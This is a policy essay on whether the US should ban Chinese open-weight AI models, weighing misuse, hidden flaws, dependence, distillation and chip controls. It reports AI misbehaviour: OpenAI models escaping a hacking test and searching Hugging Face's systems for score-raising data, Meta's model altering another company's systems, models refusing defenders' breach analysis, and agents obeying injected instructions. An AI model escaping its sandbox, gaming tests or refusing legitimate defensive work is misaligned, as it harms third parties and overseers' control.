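For much of 2026 the US government was deciding what to do about Chinese models that anyone can download, unlike the hosted American model in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Officials and legislators gave four reasons for restricting the Chinese models: people could misuse them, they could contain hidden flaws or political bias, American companies could come to depend on China, and Chinese developers had allegedly copied American models. A general ban would have some effect on all four problems, but the best narrower measure differs for each.

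### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, suggested in August 2025 that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models. By April 2026 the administration was accusing Chinese organisations of stealing American AI systems on an industrial scale, and two House committees had begun investigating American companies that use Chinese models.

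On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as the larger gpt-oss model. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that within a day Kimi K3 had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for web programming. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July.

US officials reacted before that date. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight models, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods and technology to the foreign organisations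 on that list.

American businesses objected quickly. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that cutting American start-ups off from models available abroad would raise their costs and protect established firms. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) followed two days later. Its more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed prohibition and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

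Anthropic isn't among the signatories. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He proposed export controls on powerful chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

The New York Times then reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which summarises the report, points out that cheaper Chinese models put pressure on both companies' prices. Anthropic could oppose a blanket ban and still want some Chinese models restricted without contradicting itself. OpenAI's reported lobbying is harder to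 reconcile with the letter it signed, which warns against premature restrictions on open models. Many of the other signatories also have money at stake, since Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

The White House cited national security as its reason for acting against particular models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that going further, to an outright ban, could conflict with the First Amendment, and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told CNBC that officials might worry about harming start-ups. A ban on one dangerous model would not affect most of those start-ups, but officials would have to update the ban with every release, and people can modify a banned model and rename it.

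### Law and proposals in early December

Several federal measures were in force by early December, but none stopped a private American company from using a Chinese model for ordinary business.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek, and products built on it, from civilian federal agencies | In force; signed 24 July, published 19 October |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it | In force under the 2026 defence act |
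| Licences for data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | Recommended by two House committees' chairmen on 20 November |
| Sanctions on foreign companies that extract American models' abilities | Bill backed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April |
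| Bans on specific Chinese open-weight models | Reported White House preference; none apparently issued |
| Security-testing standards for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers | Proposed by a think tank |

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the threat to use the Entity List had also not been carried out by mid-October. Lobbying continued, and on 2 December Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance was asking Congress to keep the models available.

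### What an American ban could reach

No American order could recall the copies of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 already on computers around the world. The lawyer Joe Khawam concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. For a ban on using a model, the most likely chokepoints are the American companies that distribute its files and rent out computers to run them.

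In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) of Georgetown University argues that the US could effectively ban an open-weight model through the companies that distribute and host it. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face and run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. MacCarthy is responding to the common objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He thinks a banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies would not want to use it.

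The size of the newest models supports MacCarthy's argument. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas the larger gpt-oss fits on one. Few people own that much hardware, but a criminal can rent it in another country or use a smaller model at home. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore facilities. His comparison with gun bans, which he says have made people safer, also has a weakness, because a single copy of a model, unlike a gun, can be duplicated for everyone who wants it.

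A ban would therefore mostly affect commercial hosting and business use, both of which are widespread. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The House committees' investigators warned that such figures could greatly understate the use of these models because they omit companies that run them on their own machines. The figures can also overstate it, since OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around and its data omit those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

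Price is a large part of Chinese models' appeal. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. At that extreme, a company spending $10,000 a month on a Chinese model would pay $300,000 for the same amount of text from an American one, though it would probably choose a cheaper American model that did the job less well. No one has published an estimate of what a ban would cost the whole economy.

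*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. One difficulty is deciding which models count as Chinese. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), by March developers had published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face alone. A ban that covered all these derivatives would prohibit a great deal of American work, but a company could avoid a ban on only the original models with a little fine-tuning.

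Adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List wouldn't stop American companies from using their open-weight models. SiliconANGLE wrote that a listing would in effect have barred those companies from using the models without a licence. But Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used the model in July. The list restricts what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a public file sends the company almost nothing. A listing might still deter cautious customers, and it would interfere with contracts under which an American firm shares technology with the developer.

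### Misuse, especially for hacking

When the debate began, the capabilities of Chinese models were a fairly weak reason to restrict them. In May CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models. In August The Decoder still reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best Western models on hacking tests.

In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, says that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars of computing. The committees conclude that nobody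 can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking.

A five-month lag is hardly different from a six-month one, and it fits the estimates from before September. The lag gave reasonable protection while the leading models were bad at hacking. But by 2026 a five-month-old American model could be more dangerous, and the same lag meant that anyone could soon download abilities that Anthropic had thought too risky to sell.

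Attackers have begun to use Chinese open-weight models. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kapoor and colleagues cited the absence of such attacks in 2024 and could not do so now, but the incidents don't show whether the attackers would have failed with other tools.

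An American ban would probably have prevented very little of this. The DeepSeek model was already public, and an attacker targeting banks in Seoul doesn't need an American cloud company. For misuse of models that are already available, the substitution share is close to 1 unless the attackers depend on American servers.

China's government could do more, because it can stop a model before publication. In October its Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson describe in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* how Chinese developers then became more careful. Tencent removed some hacking functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without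 publishing the weights.

Withholding weights protects Americans better than an American ban on use because it denies access to attackers everywhere. Removing hacking functions protects less if an attacker can train them back in, and it isn't clear how difficult the companies have made such retraining. The export ban was still a draft, and Beijing could enforce it selectively.

MacCarthy proposes that the United States put open models through the same government risk review as closed ones and ban those that fail. His best example is from an American company, Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which was then exempted from the voluntary review because it would be open. The exemption makes little sense because a model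 cannot be recalled once its weights are published.

This review is narrower than a ban on all Chinese models, because a model that only summarises customer complaints would presumably pass. American developers could submit their models before publication. Chinese developers wouldn't have to, so MacCarthy would make the review a condition of access to the American market and seek China's cooperation on dangers that threaten both countries. That might persuade a company that wants American business customers to submit its models. If it published a dangerous model anyway, the United States would again have only a ban, which attackers abroad could ignore.

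Critics say that reviewing an open model is pointless because users can strip its safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can do the same to a closed model. A better answer is to test the open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July gave supporters of open models their best example of what a ban could take away. ChinaTechNews.com's *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test that month, got into Hugging Face's systems through a software flaw and looked there for information that might raise their scores. OpenAI called this "unprecedented" and said the incident had compromised no customer data.

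Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the data from the attack, but leading American models refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own systems, according to *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

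Under a ban on business use, Hugging Face would have lost this tool in the middle of an emergency. But the company just needed a capable model that would do the work, from any country. A good American open-weight model might have served just as well, as might trusted access to a hosted model with fewer refusals, if OpenAI or Anthropic had already vetted Hugging Face's security staff. The breach is strong evidence that filters on hosted models can obstruct defenders, but weaker evidence for keeping Chinese models in particular. It is also a single case, and nobody has reported how much longer the analysis would have taken with an older or less capable model.

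### Acting before or after a serious incident

The signatories of Nvidia's letter wanted restrictions to come only after harm had been demonstrated. The House committees' chairmen argued for acting sooner. They cited Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, as cases in which "the warning came early" and the response "far too late". The House Intelligence Committee warned about both companies in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

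The harm done by delaying a ban depends on what the ban is meant to prevent. Delaying a ban on a Chinese model makes little difference to misuse by foreign attackers, because American law couldn't have stopped its publication or their use of it. But each month of delay lets companies build more products on Chinese models that may later need replacing. The committees' argument for acting early is therefore much stronger for dependence and hidden flaws than for hacking. The argument also applies to misuse of American open-weight models, because the government could still stop their publication.

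### Hidden flaws and political bias

The State Department says Chinese models advance Beijing's narratives and censor dissent, an accusation China's embassy in London calls baseless. Censorship can matter in a tool that summarises the news but makes little difference in one that sorts delivery orders.

The House committees warned that ordinary tests may miss a model's dangerous behaviour. Uren found this part of their report "a bit handwavy", because any AI system might have flaws that are hard to detect. According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, the investigation did not show that the three companies it examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, had suffered an attack or leaked sensitive data because they used Chinese models.

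Some measured weaknesses differ between Chinese and American models. CAISI found in 2025 that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. An agent with this weakness could obey a command an attacker had hidden in an email. Careless training and sabotage would explain the finding equally well, but a company that lets the agent handle customers' accounts is at risk either way.

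Users can take some precautions themselves. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. It also checks model files with cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the file. A hash can confirm that the file is the one the developer published but not that the developer trained the model honestly, so limiting what the model may do protects DoorDash better against a hidden flaw.

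Cloud companies could take precautions on behalf of many customers at once. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposes that the Commerce Department write security-testing practices for cloud providers that host models from untrusted developers, and that the government quickly publish its own assessments of new Chinese systems. CNAS (2026) argues that these assessments should consider what a model can do as well as how far it trails American ones. A testing duty would cover users such as Airbnb, which says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, but not companies that run a model on their own computers.

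Governments can place stricter limits on their own purchases with little effect on other users. The Department of Homeland Security based its DeepSeek order on FASCSA, the law the Pentagon also used against Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department didn't publish its evidence for the order and didn't restrict purely commercial use. Because the order also covers other vendors' products built on DeepSeek's models, a similar order against Moonshot would presumably stop agencies from buying Cursor's coding model, which is built on a Moonshot model.

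The chairmen want such an extension, and they would also prohibit Chinese models in federal contract work. Congress could write this into the annual defence bill. By mid-October the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version for 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. A rule that covered only work done for the government would leave a contractor free to use Qwen in its other business, while one that covered everything a contractor does would come close to a broad ban on use by large American companies, as Secretary Hegseth's first announcement about Anthropic had.

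The chairmen recommend removing Chinese models from sensitive functions in infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and barring operators from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. A hidden flaw could do the most damage in those functions, so keeping the models out of them would provide much of the protection of a general ban while affecting far fewer companies. But operators often don't know which models their suppliers use, so a utility might break the rule unknowingly through a vendor. The chairmen therefore also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and components inside a product.

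Procurement rules combined with limits on use in infrastructure would probably protect against hidden flaws almost as well as a ban. They would leave a gap in private business, where a flaw could still expose customers' data. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that Chan and Remler both considered an outright ban less workable than procurement rules and published findings about security risks.

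### Dependence on China

The House committees describe cheap open-weight models as a Chinese strategy in which state support keeps prices low until foreign customers find it hard to switch. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies agrees. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will ignore security to save money up front.

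Users depend less on the supplier of a downloaded model than on the supplier of a hosted one. Beijing can't switch off a copy of Kimi in an American data centre the way Washington in effect switched off Fable for foreigners in June. But it can stop the supply of new versions. Under its October proposal, models judged "world-leading" could face limits on use overseas. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing could cut off the models but isn't doing so now. Some developers have also changed their licences so that large commercial users must negotiate separate terms.

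An American ban would immediately cause the same loss that China might cause later. A ban could still be worthwhile if dependence on Chinese models were growing quickly and would become much more expensive to undo. But the committees themselves say that replacing a model can take months, while replacing Huawei's equipment took years. A company that only sends requests through OpenRouter can switch much faster than one that has fine-tuned a Chinese model on its own data.

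The alternative is to give American companies other models to use. Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab publish open-weight models, but Uren considers them worse than the Chinese ones. The House report recommends a national programme that would provide public computing power, shared testing facilities and guaranteed federal purchases. The programme would also give American developers of open models lawful access to leading American models for training, which amounts to legal distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic would have reasons to resist giving this access.

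Even a ban that worked perfectly in the United States would not reduce the use of Chinese models in Brazil or Germany, whereas subsidies could produce a good American open-weight model that gave companies there an alternative too. But subsidies may fail. Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to match the Chinese models' price and quality, and matching them could take longer than the government is willing to wait. American open-weight models would also bring back the misuse problem, and the government would have helped to publish the weights.

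### Distillation

Moonshot disputes Kratsios's accusation about Kimi K3, saying the model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Fable 5 had been public for only about eighteen days before K3 came out, so any copying from it could have affected only the last stage of training. Earlier Claude models had been available for much longer.

In September, American security agencies published a warning about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The same month, Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several of them, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to part of an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

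Banning models built by copying other models is a poor remedy for the copying. A ban doesn't recover what was copied, and the developer loses little income from a model it gives away, though it would lose some from paid access and licences. The better argument for a ban is that shutting the developer out of the American market might deter further copying.

Providers can act earlier by blocking distillation of their models. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced new protections in October. One stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning step by step. Another separates its models from one another more strictly. These measures don't restrict published models, but a determined company can open new accounts through intermediaries, and honest developers may lose features they used. Anthropic has good reason to keep improving these defences,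 because competitors could otherwise use its models to train their own for the price of a subscription.

The law can also target the methods used to copy a model. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, would enforce existing rules against fraudulent accounts and prosecute the theft of trade secrets where they apply. He points out that distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is an ordinary technique, and that the wrong lies in how somebody gained access and used the outputs. SecurityWeek reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to set up a process to identify and punish foreign actors that extract "key technical features" of closed American models, including with sanctions. Sanctions would be easier to justify than a ban on the models because the government would have to name who had done the copying. Proving how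 much of a finished model came from copied answers would be much harder.

### The rule on remote computing

The strongest measure the United States has taken restricts access to chips before a model is built. American export controls already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese developers rented them in places such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to National Law Review, linked data centres count together, and chips already installed can come under the rule if the centre later takes on such a customer.

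The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is enough for small projects but far less than developers use to train a leading model. Data centres already above the limit need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and officials will decide case by case.

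Chan expects anti-distillation measures to slow updates to existing models sooner than this rule, because copied answers help mostly in the final stages of training. Limits on computing affect the long early stage that a new flagship model requires. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas computing. If releases came every twelve months instead of every six, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The public would then be using an older model, unless another developer had published a better one.

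The rule that took effect on 19 November may have less effect on Zhipu, whose model caused the alarm about hacking in September, than on Moonshot. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its chips. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, has missed its expected November release. The rule took effect too late to explain much of that delay, but one source said the restrictions could push the release into early 2027 or later.

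Chinese companies are also looking for ways round the rule. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that some are exploring the use of data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms without obvious ties to China. Others have built computing clusters in China from smuggled chips, though industry insiders say these are far too small to meet demand. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, and the result will be the first good indication of how much the rule can delay the best Chinese models.

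Controlling computing power can delay a dangerous model for attackers in every country, which a ban on use can't do. It is also narrower for American users, because they keep every model already published. But it slows models that would be good at translation or medicine as much as models that would be good at hacking. A year from now, the newest open-weight models available to American businesses could therefore be older than they would have been without the controls. That would be a milder version of the loss those businesses warned about in July.
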